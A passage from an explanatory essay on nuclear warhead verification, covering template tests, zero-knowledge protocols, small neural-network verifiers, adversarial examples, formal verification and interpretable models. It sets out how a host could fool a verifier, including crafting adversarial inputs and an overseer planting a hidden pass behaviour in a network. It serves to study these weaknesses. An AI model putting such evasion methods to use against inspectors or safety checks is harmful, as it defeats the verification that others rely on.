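where M is the measured count in a bin and T is the template's count. Statisticians call the total chi-squared. Squaring makes excesses and shortfalls both count as differences. The division by T allows for chance, because a radioactive source that gives 100 counts on average will often give 90 or 110.

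With three bins, the sum is easy to do by hand. Suppose the template is 100, 200 and 100, and a container gives 110, 190 and 95. The bins contribute 100/100, 100/200 and 25/100, for a total of 1.75. Differences of that size often arise by chance. A second container gives 140, 150 and 100. Its total is 1,600/100 plus 2,500/200 plus zero, or 28.5, and chance would produce a total that high only about three times in a million. A threshold of 15 would pass the first container and fail the second.

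Kütt and Glaser tested IBX II on small laboratory sources in place of warheads. They used cobalt-60 as the genuine item and the same cobalt with a weak caesium-137 source behind it as the fake. They measured each 150 times, and a threshold score of 100 separated the two groups cleanly. Glaser and colleagues later applied the twelve-bin test to 100 measurements of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball, which all scored well below a threshold of 30. At that threshold, a genuine item would fail by chance about once in 1,000 measurements. In a treaty covering 300 warheads, that gives roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm, unless the parties agree to repeat a failed test.

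Both experiments compared an object with a template made from the same object. Two real warheads of the same type differ in age and in the exact composition of their metal, and the test is sensitive enough for these differences to affect the result. An average bin in IBX II holds about 22,000 counts. If ageing raised one such bin by 5 per cent, that bin alone would add about 55 to the score, and a genuine warhead would fail at a threshold of 30.

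The designers of TRIS allowed for variation in warheads. In Seager's table of energy ranges, most of the ranges that reveal uranium-235, uranium-238 or plutonium-239 have a tolerance of 1 or 2 per cent. A range dominated by americium, which builds up as plutonium ages, has a tolerance of 20 per cent, and the processor ignores two ranges altogether. Each allowance prevents false alarms but also makes cheating somewhat easier. The two governments would have to negotiate the figures, though only the host knows how much its warheads vary.

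Glaser and colleagues also moved the template from electronic memory to a punched card. The host punches the twelve numbers into the card, which has 512 positions. The device publishes a hash of the card, and at each later inspection the inspector checks that the hash is the same. Some positions hold arbitrary filler, because otherwise an inspector could try likely sets of counts until one produced the published hash. To reveal part of the template later, the host can lay a mask with a few windows over the card. One mask shows only the bin dominated by the welding rods, whose contribution both sides know, so the inspector can check that the calibration was honest.

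### Why an old chip is only evidence

Two arguments support using the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. First, its designers could not have known that it would one day be used to inspect warheads, and any flaw planted then would have had to remain undiscovered for more than forty years and be useful against software that did not yet exist. Second, hobbyists have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser think that possibly no other processor is better understood at this level.

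Both arguments apply to the 6502's design, but an inspector has to trust a particular chip. The 6502 is still in production, and as many as ten billion may have been made. A host with a chip factory could make a modern chip that behaves like a 6502 until it receives a signal, and put it in an old-looking package. Kütt and Glaser planned to use X-ray microscopy to compare chips with the known circuit, or to find a way to confirm the chips' age, but they had done neither when they published.

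The rest of the machine also needs checking. The Apple's memory chips contain far more transistors than its processor, although these repeat in a regular grid. The two added cards are new and carry a commercial digitiser and a commercial high-voltage module. A planted fault in the digitiser could falsify the spectrum before it reached the 6502. Old hardware is still a good choice because it avoids the use of a modern processor, the part of a computer where a trick would be hardest to find. A planted flaw in a genuine old processor is very unlikely, but the inspector still has to establish that the processor is genuine.

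### Dividing the device between the two sides

Engineers at Sandia have recently tried to reduce the need to trust the processor. Polack and colleagues divide a detector into six kinds of module: power supply, detector, pulse electronics, histogram builder, processor and output. Data can flow only forwards, from the detector towards the output, so a compromised processor cannot alter the detector's behaviour. The histogram builder sorts pulses into a small number of bins before any data reach the processor. A processor that receives only a dozen totals has little information to leak, and a coded signal in the radiation is less likely to reach it intact.

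The parties could also take turns supplying modules, so that each module would sit between two from the other side. Each side would then control the inputs and outputs of the other's modules. At that stage, Polack and colleagues had a design but no finished hardware.

In *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2023) chose an FPGA to run such a system because a general-purpose processor includes functions that the measurement does not need and an attacker might use. In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024) at Sandia proposed a new arrangement in which the host provides the hardware that handles the secret data and the inspector provides the program that runs on it. Each side brings its own black computer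 to receive the result. The inspector's program can process the spectrum in any way, but only the host's hardware can send anything out.

The Sandia scheme is simple in a different sense from the Apple IIe. Its FPGA is a much more complicated chip than the Apple's 6502, and Kütt and Glaser list FPGAs among the features that made earlier barriers hard to trust. The scheme relies on neither side knowing what the other will bring, which works best if the inspector can change the program after the host has handed over the hardware. But the host will want to examine any program before it runs beside a warhead, and the longer the host has the program, the better its engineers can prepare hardware that runs it incorrectly.

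### Removing the electronics

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a test that never records the secret, so there is nothing for a barrier to hide. A zero-knowledge protocol proves that a statement is true, in this case that two containers hold identical objects, without revealing anything else.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) built a working version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. They fired neutrons through an object at a row of seven detectors filled with tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, so the pattern of bubbles is a crude radiograph, recorded without a circuit.

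In an inspection, the host prepares the detectors in private. Suppose the sides agree that every detector should finish with about 1,200 bubbles, and the host knows that a genuine warhead will produce 500 in the third detector. The host puts 700 bubbles there beforehand. If the object is genuine, the inspector counts about 1,200 in every detector, which is the result an empty beam would have given. Even the random scatter around 1,200 is the same, so the inspector learns nothing about the warhead. If the object is a dummy that lets through enough neutrons to make 700 bubbles, the third detector ends up with 1,400, an excess of 200 when the normal scatter is only about 35.

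The host could instead prepare detectors to match the dummy. To prevent this, the inspector randomly decides which set of detectors goes with which object, and one of the objects is a trusted reference warhead. A mismatched pair shows up in the bubble count, whereas the random choice in the duplicate-set rule of 1990 helped only if engineers could recognise a doctored part. With nine dummies and one real reference, the host's best plan is to prepare nine false sets and one true one. There is a one-in-ten chance that the true set goes to the reference and every pair matches. Otherwise some pairs are mismatched, and if the test fails to detect this one time in ten, the host's total chance of escape is 0.1 plus 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. Repeating the test at other angles lowers that chance.

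Philippe and colleagues used arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes in place of warheads. The matching arrangement gave a flat result. They clearly detected a left-right swap, an added steel cube and a missing one. The result was weaker when they replaced one steel cube with an aluminium one. Chance would produce such a result 1.3 per cent of the time, and they recommended a stricter test or more repeats for differences that small.

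A Sandia panel that reviewed the original proposal liked the inspector's late choice but found several difficulties. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that the procedure proves only that the objects are the same. If the reference is not a real warhead, they could all be empty containers. The reference must also be present at every test, and someone has to guard its identity between inspections for as long as the treaty lasts.

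The secrecy is also fragile because it depends on a perfect match. A slightly misaligned container leaves bright and dark edges that show where the parts inside begin and end. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would see the host's preparation in full and could work out the radiograph by subtraction. Philippe and colleagues regard the leak from a failed match as a deterrent to cheating, but a technician's mistake would expose an honest host's secrets in the same way. Because of this risk, the host may also refuse to let the inspector see the equipment reject a false object, and without such a demonstration it is hard to know that the equipment can. The panel suggested tipping the detectors into a box before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector cannot tell which position each came from.

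A later design needs no secret preparation, but it returns to electronic counting. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) use a patterned mask and count the neutrons that pass through it from the objects themselves. The pattern is antisymmetric, meaning that where one half has an opening, the other has a wall. Two identical objects therefore cancel out each other's patterns, and a count above or below set limits means that they differ. In twenty laboratory trials, the alarm rates for one of the two kinds of measurement agreed with the model's predictions. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements*, this line of work aims to leave the inspector in control of the detector throughout.

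### What these devices cannot judge

A green light from a template device means only that one object resembles another within an agreed tolerance. Glaser and colleagues accept that a detector that only receives radiation can be fooled, and they suggest following it with more thorough measurements of randomly selected items. A template device cannot confirm a type of warhead for which no trusted reference exists.

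Even a sound device can fail if inspectors don't know enough about the building where it is used. In a 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, Norwegian inspectors planned how they would use a radiation detector in a storage building. The British hosts, playing a fictional nuclear power, would not show them building plans or discuss how the containers were made. Norway and the United Kingdom reported that the inspectors could not identify routes by which material might leave the building, or tell whether the host could fake a measurement there. A person might work out an answer from delivery records, photographs and the behaviour of staff, but a machine that compares twelve numbers cannot use any of these.

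Such a device also cannot adapt when the question changes. Polack and colleagues note that treaty talks move too fast for engineers to develop a specialised instrument from scratch, so designers have to guess years ahead what negotiators will want to measure. Modules that can be combined in different ways would help, as long as the new question is still about radiation.

Greater sensitivity usually requires more complicated software, as Kütt and colleagues observed when they discussed improvements to the first IBX. That device's comparison took about five lines of code. They suggested machine learning as an alternative. Other researchers have since trained small neural networks to replace the template, so engineers have trained weights to examine instead of a sum they can do by hand.

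## Small neural networks trained for one inspection task

The Apple IIe's test works because someone can specify in advance how far a genuine item may differ from the template. For some measurements nobody can write such a rule, because the result depends on things the inspector does not know. For example, a very small nuclear test inside a steel vessel leaves fission products behind, and an inspector outside the vessel can compare their gamma rays with those of the leftover plutonium. The ratio rises with the explosive yield, but it also depends on how much plutonium the host used, how long ago the test took place and how much radiation the vessel absorbed. In *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 66 million combinations of such conditions and trained a model on 82 ratios from each. The model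 correctly classified over 95 per cent of tests as above or below a threshold of 1 kilogram of TNT, even when the yield was within about 100 grams of the threshold. It consists of decision trees rather than a neural network, but it shows that training can help when nobody can write the rule in advance.

Neural networks are attractive for warhead inspection because they might recognise a whole class of objects without a template. *Use of artificial neural networks in measuring characteristics of shielded plutonium* (2012) describes networks trained on about 400 simulated spectra. They estimated the isotopic ratio and age of plutonium and were meant to serve as an information barrier.

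### What an engineer can no longer check by hand

An engineer can see from the formula for the chi-squared test that a mismatch in one bin can never cancel a mismatch in another. A network has both positive and negative weights, so an excess in one bin can offset a shortage in another, and which combinations cancel depends on all the weights together.

*Algorithmically Secure Classification of Weapons-Grade Nuclear Material for Treaty Verification* (Komkov, Hecht and colleagues, 2023) describes a network built at Sandia that uses this kind of mixing to protect the host. Each gamma ray falls into one of 8,127 energy channels, and the device adds that channel's weights to a set of running totals (1,024 in the most accurate version). It never stores the spectrum. A small network then uses the totals to decide whether the object contains weapons-grade material. It was right 86 per cent of the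 time on simulated data, compared with 89 per cent without the protective layer. Human analysts could not identify any spectrum reconstructed from the totals, but Komkov and colleagues had not yet proved that reconstruction was impossible.

With 8,127 channels and only 1,024 totals, many different spectra must produce exactly the same totals. This hides the warhead's spectrum, but it also lets a fake with the right totals pass. The Apple's twelve bins have the same weakness, since the test cannot detect counts that move within a bin, but in that case an engineer can describe in one sentence which fakes would pass.

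Simplifying the network can recover some of that clarity. In *List-Mode Inference Using Linear Classifiers for Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, Padilla, Komkov and colleagues used a classifier that multiplies each channel by one weight per class and adds up the results. They could plot all its weights on a chart, where an engineer can see which gamma-ray energies count for or against weapons-grade plutonium.

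### A Chinese scheme that replaces the template

*Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, by Lyu, Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy (2025), proposes a neutron test that needs no reference warhead. The test is meant to avoid both the "golden warhead" problem and the risk that a template leaks the host's secrets.

The whole experiment is a computer simulation that follows neutrons along random paths through the apparatus. An americium-lithium source sits 30 centimetres from the warhead component. Most of its neutrons have too little energy to split uranium-238 but can split uranium-235, the isotope that makes uranium useful for weapons. The neutrons from these fissions reach a polyethylene wall 10 centimetres thick, with 400 holes in a 20-by-20 grid. Polyethylene rods fill 60 per cent of the holes, in a random pattern that the host chooses and the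 inspector does not know. The 1,024 bubble detectors behind the wall do not respond to neutrons below 500 keV, which screens out interference from the source.

A map of the detector readings shows that the object is round, but adding the wall makes the map change with the pattern of rods, and the round shape disappears. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with two patterns, but they don't measure how much a skilled analyst could still recover.

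Each simulated inspection gives the network a grid of neutron counts and the correct answer, 1 for a genuine warhead and 0 for a fake. In one fake, the uranium-235 content is 49 per cent instead of 96.3. In another, 4 of the component's 12 kilograms of uranium are missing. Lyu and colleagues report that the network also recognises other warhead designs, which they do not publish.

Lyu and colleagues also tried loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead's. The network classified these as a genuine warhead, which they wanted because it suggests that the network has not learned the warhead's design. But a host could present spare uranium and keep the warhead, much as it could satisfy the Russian AVNG device with a can of plutonium. Although the network replaces a template, it checks only two attributes, mass and enrichment. That might be enough for a treaty that requires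 states to give up weapons-grade uranium, but not for one that requires them to dismantle warheads.

It is also unclear how much the network contributes. Both fakes send out visibly fewer neutrons, and the wall blocks about the same share of neutrons whatever the pattern, because the number of rods is fixed. Adding up all 1,024 readings might therefore separate the genuine component from these fakes as well as the network does. Lyu and colleagues do not make this comparison or describe a fake with a hidden neutron source that makes up the shortfall.

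The paper gives neither an error rate nor the number of simulated inspections used. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector*, a South China Morning Post report, mentions millions of virtual components and "extremely high accuracy", but neither claim appears in the paper.

In an actual inspection, the host would declare its nuclear material. The two sides would then run the simulations, train the network and seal the finished program together. They would also prepare numbered sets of rods and detectors, and the inspector would pick one set at random. The host would build the wall, the inspector would switch on the neutron source, and the sealed program would output its result.

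Joint training lets both sides see where the weights came from, but if the simulated warheads closely resemble real ones, the inspector can learn the design from the training data. If they don't, the network may make mistakes on real warheads. In *Sim-to-real supervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification* (2024), a network trained only on simulated gamma-ray spectra identified 75 per cent of real ones correctly, and further training on 64 real spectra raised this to 96 per cent. For warheads, the host would want to keep such real spectra secret.

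Lyu and colleagues expect repeated inspections to catch a cheat, and compare them to a puzzle about a ring-shaped tunnel with a locked door inside. Someone without the password has an even chance of coming out on the side a second person names, so the chance of succeeding sixteen times in a row is one in 65,536. Repetition helps here because each round is independent. But a fake that the network misclassifies because of a gap in the network's training could pass all sixteen rounds.

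A related Chinese design has no trained weights. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Study on Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technology Based on Physical Encryption*, also scramble the radiation with a mask, but they classify an item by finding the most similar examples in a stored library. An engineer can look up the examples that decided a verdict. In simulations, the system detected slight changes of shape and a drop in enrichment from 96 per cent to 70 per cent or below.

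### Comparing two encrypted measurements

An earlier design keeps the template and uses the network to make the comparison. Turturica and Iancu (2023), in *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, simulated a beam of gamma rays that makes atomic nuclei absorb and re-emit radiation at energies specific to each isotope. The beam scans 900 points across the object, and eight detectors each sort the returning radiation into 750 energy bins. One measurement therefore contains 5.4 million numbers, whereas the Apple IIe compares twelve.

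Turturica and Iancu used a Siamese network, which has two identical branches with the same weights. One branch receives the template measurement and the other the item's. Each reduces its measurement to 720 numbers, and a final layer turns the differences between the two lists into a similarity score between 0 and 1. Because the network learns to compare objects rather than to recognise a particular one, they could train it on made-up objects and test it on a published model of a Soviet warhead. They counted changes in isotopic content of less than 10 per cent as normal variation.

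The full network was right in 30 of the 32 validation cases (93.8 per cent). With so few cases, the true error rate could be as high as one in five.

Turturica and Iancu wanted to run the network without showing anyone the measurements, so they used homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to do arithmetic on numbers that stay encrypted. In a crude version that works for addition, the host disguises 20 as 520 and 30 as 330. Someone else adds the disguised numbers and returns 850, and the host subtracts the 800 it added to get the correct sum, 50. Real schemes are far more secure and can also handle the other operations in a network.

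Every operation on the encrypted numbers adds some noise, which the computer must keep reducing before it corrupts the result. The computation this takes grows roughly exponentially with the length of the numbers. The software that Turturica and Iancu used could handle only seven bits, or 128 different values, and the running totals inside a large network soon exceed that. They therefore had to build a much smaller network, which received 750 numbers from one detector at one point on the object. It could compare isotopes, but its input contained no information about shape.

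Without encryption, the reduced network made no mistakes on 34 cases. With encryption, its accuracy over sixteen repetitions fell to 93.4 per cent. It rejected every fake, but also 22.5 per cent of the genuine warheads. At that rate, about 68 genuine warheads would fail in a treaty covering 300, and each failure would look like possible cheating. The encrypted runs took about 350 hours on a single processor thread. Faster software may lift the limit on network size, but *Homomorphic Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Inference* (2025) still found performance limits with simple image and text classifiers.

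Encryption also does not prevent whoever decrypts the similarity score from lying about it, and Turturica and Iancu leave the handling of keys to later work. Physical zero-knowledge methods avoid this problem by scrambling the measurement before a computer receives it. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a version that does not require authenticating digital hardware.

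### How a copy of the network helps a cheat

In Turturica and Iancu's scheme, an independent overseer owns the network, runs it on encrypted data, and allows each side a limited number of test measurements. Neither the host nor the inspector may examine the network. Arms control practice usually lets the host take the equipment apart, but Turturica and Iancu reject this because a host with a copy of the network could search for inputs that fool it.

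An adversarial example is an input that is very close to an ordinary one but is misclassified by a network. Suppose a simple network adds 750 numbers, some with a plus sign and others with a minus sign. If random noise changes every number by 0.01, most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.3. Someone who knows the signs can choose changes of the same size that all push the total in one direction, moving it by 7.5. A test with random noise would therefore make the network look stable when it was not. In a larger network, an attacker who has the weights can calculate which direction to push each input number, make a small change, and repeat.

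Small, deliberate changes to the kinds of data that inspectors use can fool these networks. In *Deep Deception*, Farley and Katinas altered images of uranium hexafluoride cylinders, which nuclear inspectors monitor. Every altered image fooled a highly accurate classifier, although a person could not see the changes. *Application of adversarial learning for identification of radionuclides in gamma-ray spectra* reports that changes consistent with the normal random variation in gamma-ray counts can also fool a network. Adding a second program to catch altered inputs may not help much, because *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes ways around ten such detectors.

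However, a host has to present an object, not just a file of numbers. Turturica and Iancu argue that the host could not build objects matching most of the spectra an attacker could calculate. This is a good point, but it depends on their assumption that nobody has tampered with the measuring equipment. The equipment belongs to the host in their scheme, and a host that could alter the data before encryption would not need to build an object that matches the spectrum.

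The Chinese scheme gives the host an easier way to cheat. The host takes part in training the network, so it could keep a copy. It also chooses which holes in the wall to fill. There are more than 10^115 ways to fill 240 of the 400 holes, so before the inspection the host could simulate a fake behind millions of patterns and build the wall that gives the fake its highest score. Lyu and colleagues do not discuss this attack. Letting the inspector choose the pattern would prevent it, but an inspector who knows the pattern could try to undo the scrambling and recover the warhead's shape.

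### The case for opening the network

Keeping the weights secret protects the inspector only while the host does not have them. A treaty may last for decades, and if the host's intelligence service steals the weights in that time, the host can learn to produce passing results, which the inspector will go on trusting.

A host may not need to steal the network to fool it. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes that an adversarial example made for one network may also fool another trained independently. The host could follow the published training method, build its own network, and look for fakes that fool it. Limiting the number of test measurements does not prevent this, because the host makes all its attempts on its own network.

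Secrecy also makes verification depend on trusting the overseer. If the overseer had trained the network to pass one unusual spectrum, a few test measurements would almost certainly not reveal this. Turturica and Iancu acknowledge that the overseer could also extract information about the training data from the network, which matters to the host if those data describe real warheads.

Another reason to let experts examine the weights is that weak defences often look strong until someone attacks them with full access. Defensive distillation was supposed to reduce the success rate of attacks to 0.5 per cent, but *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* recounts that Carlini and Wagner's later attacks succeeded every time. If the two governments' engineers can't try such attacks, they won't know how weak their verifier is.

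On balance, if a network has to be kept secret to be secure, that is a reason not to rely on it. A host that knows the chi-squared formula learns only that its fake must match the template in all twelve bins, which it probably knew already. A network that both sides can safely examine would have to be about as hard to exploit as that formula. Until such a network exists, the timing of disclosure could help. If the host had to seal its containers before the two sides trained the network, it could not tailor the objects to the final weights. It could still tailor them to a practice network, so cheating would be harder but not impossible.

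### Attempts to harden small networks

The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which engineers alter inputs to fool the network during training and teach it the correct answers for them. *Application of adversarial learning for identification of radionuclides in gamma-ray spectra* uses this method on a network trained on simulated spectra and tests the network on data from a real detector.

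Recent results on images suggest that adversarial training helps, up to a point. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) tests a small classifier that sorts inputs into categories an engineer can examine. Training against stronger attacks made the classifier harder to fool, but each increase in strength took more computing time and brought a smaller gain. Adversarial training also increased the number of categories an engineer would have to check.

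Larger models do not remove the problem either. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts that accuracy on attacked images will level off near 90 per cent. People also score about 90 per cent, because roughly a tenth of the attacks change the picture so much that the original label no longer fits. The same work slightly improved on the previous best result with a model one-third the size, so a smaller network is not necessarily less robust. Still, *Position* (2025), a critique of research in this field, describes progress as slow even on the simple problem of resisting small changes. It argues that language models are even harder to defend because they have no single, well-defined task to secure.

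These results come mostly from images, which an attacker can alter far more freely than a host can alter the radiation from a container. Warhead networks may therefore be harder to fool, but neither Lyu and colleagues nor Turturica and Iancu report attacking their own networks. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* instead limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. If engineers know this limit, they can sometimes prove that no change to the input below a certain size will alter the verdict, and the proof holds even if the host has the network's weights.

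## Proving properties of a network and building models that explain themselves

A proof about a network can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose a small network replaces the Apple IIe's chi-squared test and reads twelve bins, each with 1,000 possible values. Engineers can test only a tiny fraction of the 10^36 possible spectra, and a host looking for a fake that passes can search among the rest. Formal verification follows a whole set of inputs through a network at once. Engineers give a proof tool the network's weights, the set of inputs (say, every spectrum within 1 per cent of a reference) and a property that the output should have for all of them. The tool proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or stops without an answer.

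### Working with ranges instead of numbers

A network with one neuron is enough to show the method. Its two inputs, x1 and x2, are detector readings that each lie somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The neuron computes

h = max(0, x1 − x2)

and the output is 1 − 2h. An output above 0.5 turns the lamp green. The engineers want to know whether every pair of readings in this range gives a green lamp.

The simplest technique, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity at each step. The difference x1 − x2 is lowest at 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and highest at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The neuron replaces negative values with zero, so h lies between 0 and 0.2, and the output lies between 0.6 and 1. This is above 0.5, which proves the property for every pair. If the readings could range from 0.3 to 0.7, the lower bound on the output would drop to 0.2. The property would then be false,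 because readings of 0.7 and 0.3 actually give 0.2, which anyone can confirm by running the network on them.

Interval bounds can also fail to prove something true, because they don't track where a number came from. Suppose two neurons each copy the same reading x, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true difference is always zero, but the method treats the copies as independent and puts the difference between −0.2 and 0.2. If the output is 1 − 3 × max(0, difference), it is always 1, but the method can only prove that it is at least 0.4. In a deep network, the bounds get looser with each layer.

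One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If the tool cuts the range of x at 0.5, the difference appears to lie between −0.1 and 0.1 in each half. The output is therefore at least 0.7 in both halves, which completes the proof. But the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs split. Halving the range of each of twelve bins gives 4,096 cases, and halving each of the 1,024 detector readings in the Chinese neutron scheme gives a number with 309 digits. Tools can instead split on neurons, since a neuron like the one above either outputs zero or passes its input unchanged. Tools can skip most of these cases because the bounds often show that a neuron cannot switch between the two behaviors, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

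Recording which quantities share a source can reduce the need for splitting. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a standard way to do this. The reading x becomes 0.5 + 0.1e, where e can be anything from −1 to 1. Both copies of x contain the same e, so it cancels when the network subtracts them, and the tool gets exactly zero.

### What proof tools could do in 2026

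Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for thirteen tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Its results varied widely with the kind of network:

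| Network | Weights | Inputs | Property | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Advice obeys a rule throughout a region of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | 30 | All points in a box around a sentence's paraphrases get the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | No small change to the pixels alters the label | 160 of 200 |
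| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The same | 123 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The same, for changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

A network's number of weights is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems are easier because they let only one pixel change. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are hard to verify even when tiny, partly because they multiply together quantities that depend on the same inputs. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. However, the organisers can catch a false proof only if they have a counterexample, and the designers of this problem set had removed most cases where an attack could find one. ACT also received ten penalties elsewhere, so 123 is the safer figure.

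Designers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but this makes the network less accurate. One such classifier in the competition sorts small photographs into ten categories and gets 83.5 per cent right, compared with well over 90 per cent for ordinary networks. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66 per cent of the photographs that the label was right and would stay right if every colour value shifted by up to 2 steps out of 255. A version trained to withstand shifts of 8 steps got 57.2 per cent right, with proofs for 35.5 per cent.

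Two governments would also have to trust the proof tool. Eight of the thirteen tools drew at least one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample, including one for the winner. Rounding can also invalidate a proof, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round their results. Each government could write its own tool and compare answers, which takes less work than it used to. A two-person team at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it settled 3,108 problems without a penalty. Tools based on the same published methods could still share a mistake, so the organisers want every proof to eventually be in a form that a separate program can check.

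None of this yet extends to a modern language model. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) obtained guarantees about which earlier word a part of GPT-2 attends to most. GPT-2 is a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights in its smallest version. The guarantees cover only tiny changes to the numbers that represent each word, 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other word, so they do not cover swapping even one word for another. Beyond the first layer, they also rest partly on sampled estimates with a safety margin. Computing them for a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights took about 45 minutes per example.

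### Proofs that use knowledge of the internals

A proof can be much shorter if its author knows how the network works. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This takes roughly 2^47 arithmetic operations and proves an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent.

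Gross and colleagues then examined the weights. The models attend about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the number one below it, and they copy whatever they attend to into the output. A proof that uses this knowledge needs to cover only sequences with at most three different numbers. It takes about four million times fewer operations and guarantees 95.3 per cent accuracy. A proof sixteen times shorter than that one guarantees only 70 per cent for the same models. The guarantee shrinks because the weights contain small irregularities that the explanation leaves out, and a proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. Over many layers, that assumption can make the guarantee worthless.

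Later work applied the method to harder arithmetic. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof of how a network adds numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers a more general family of operations and finds that a better explanation gives a shorter proof and a tighter bound. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. AI systems could write them instead, but the irregularities in the weights would remain.

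Average accuracy is also the wrong property to prove for a treaty, because the host chooses which input the verifier receives. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent allows errors on almost 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. A proof that allows no exceptions would be more useful to an inspector, even if it covered a much smaller set of inputs.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has settled for estimates instead of proofs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of predicting a network's outputs better than random testing can. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves this for wide, untrained networks with random weights. The method is still far from handling trained networks in which someone may have planted hidden behavior.

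### Models that people can read

Designers can also choose a model that an engineer can follow from input to verdict. A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a computer tries in order. The Russian AVNG device is close to one. It rejects an item that fails any of the three plutonium checks and passes any other item. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so an engineer can plot every curve and see what each input contributes. The chi-squared score is an additive model of twelve bins. An additive model cannot express a rule such as "high americium is acceptable only if the plutonium is old" unless its designers add a term for that pair of inputs.

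Properties of additive models are also easy to prove. Interval bounds become loose when one input reaches the output by two routes, as in the x − x example. In a simple additive model, each input has only one route, so adding up the worst value of each curve gives the exact worst case, with no splitting.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models that explain themselves for serious decisions, instead of building a black box and then trying to explain it. An explanation added afterwards is a second model, which may not match the first. Rudin thinks models that explain themselves often lose little or no accuracy, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or income. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be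 simple. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and expresses doubt that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box.

This is plausible for radiation measurements. The model that estimated the yield of small nuclear tests used 82 named ratios, which is the kind of data Rudin has in mind, and it would be worth testing how well a short rule list does on them. The search would take some effort, because 100 possible thresholds for each ratio would give 8,200 conditions and about 550 billion ordered lists of three.

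The argument is weaker for photographs, computer code and documents. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so an engineer would learn nothing from a curve showing its contribution. The host of a treaty inspection can also read the model, which is a bigger problem than it would be for a hospital or a bank. For example, anyone who reads AVNG's rules can see that a can of spare plutonium will pass.

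### Language models with most of their weights set to zero

OpenAI researchers have tried to make language models readable in a similar way. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so an engineer may be able to trace them.

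The researchers gave the models twenty simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its answers. The remaining part was about sixteen times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. For the quotation-mark task, it had nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects its type, and a later layer copies the type to the end of the text. Working out a mechanism like this took about a day.

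The explanations were good enough to predict a failure. One model counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and their test confirmed it. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. In a treaty, the host's engineers could use the same kind of reasoning to look for a fake that passes verification.

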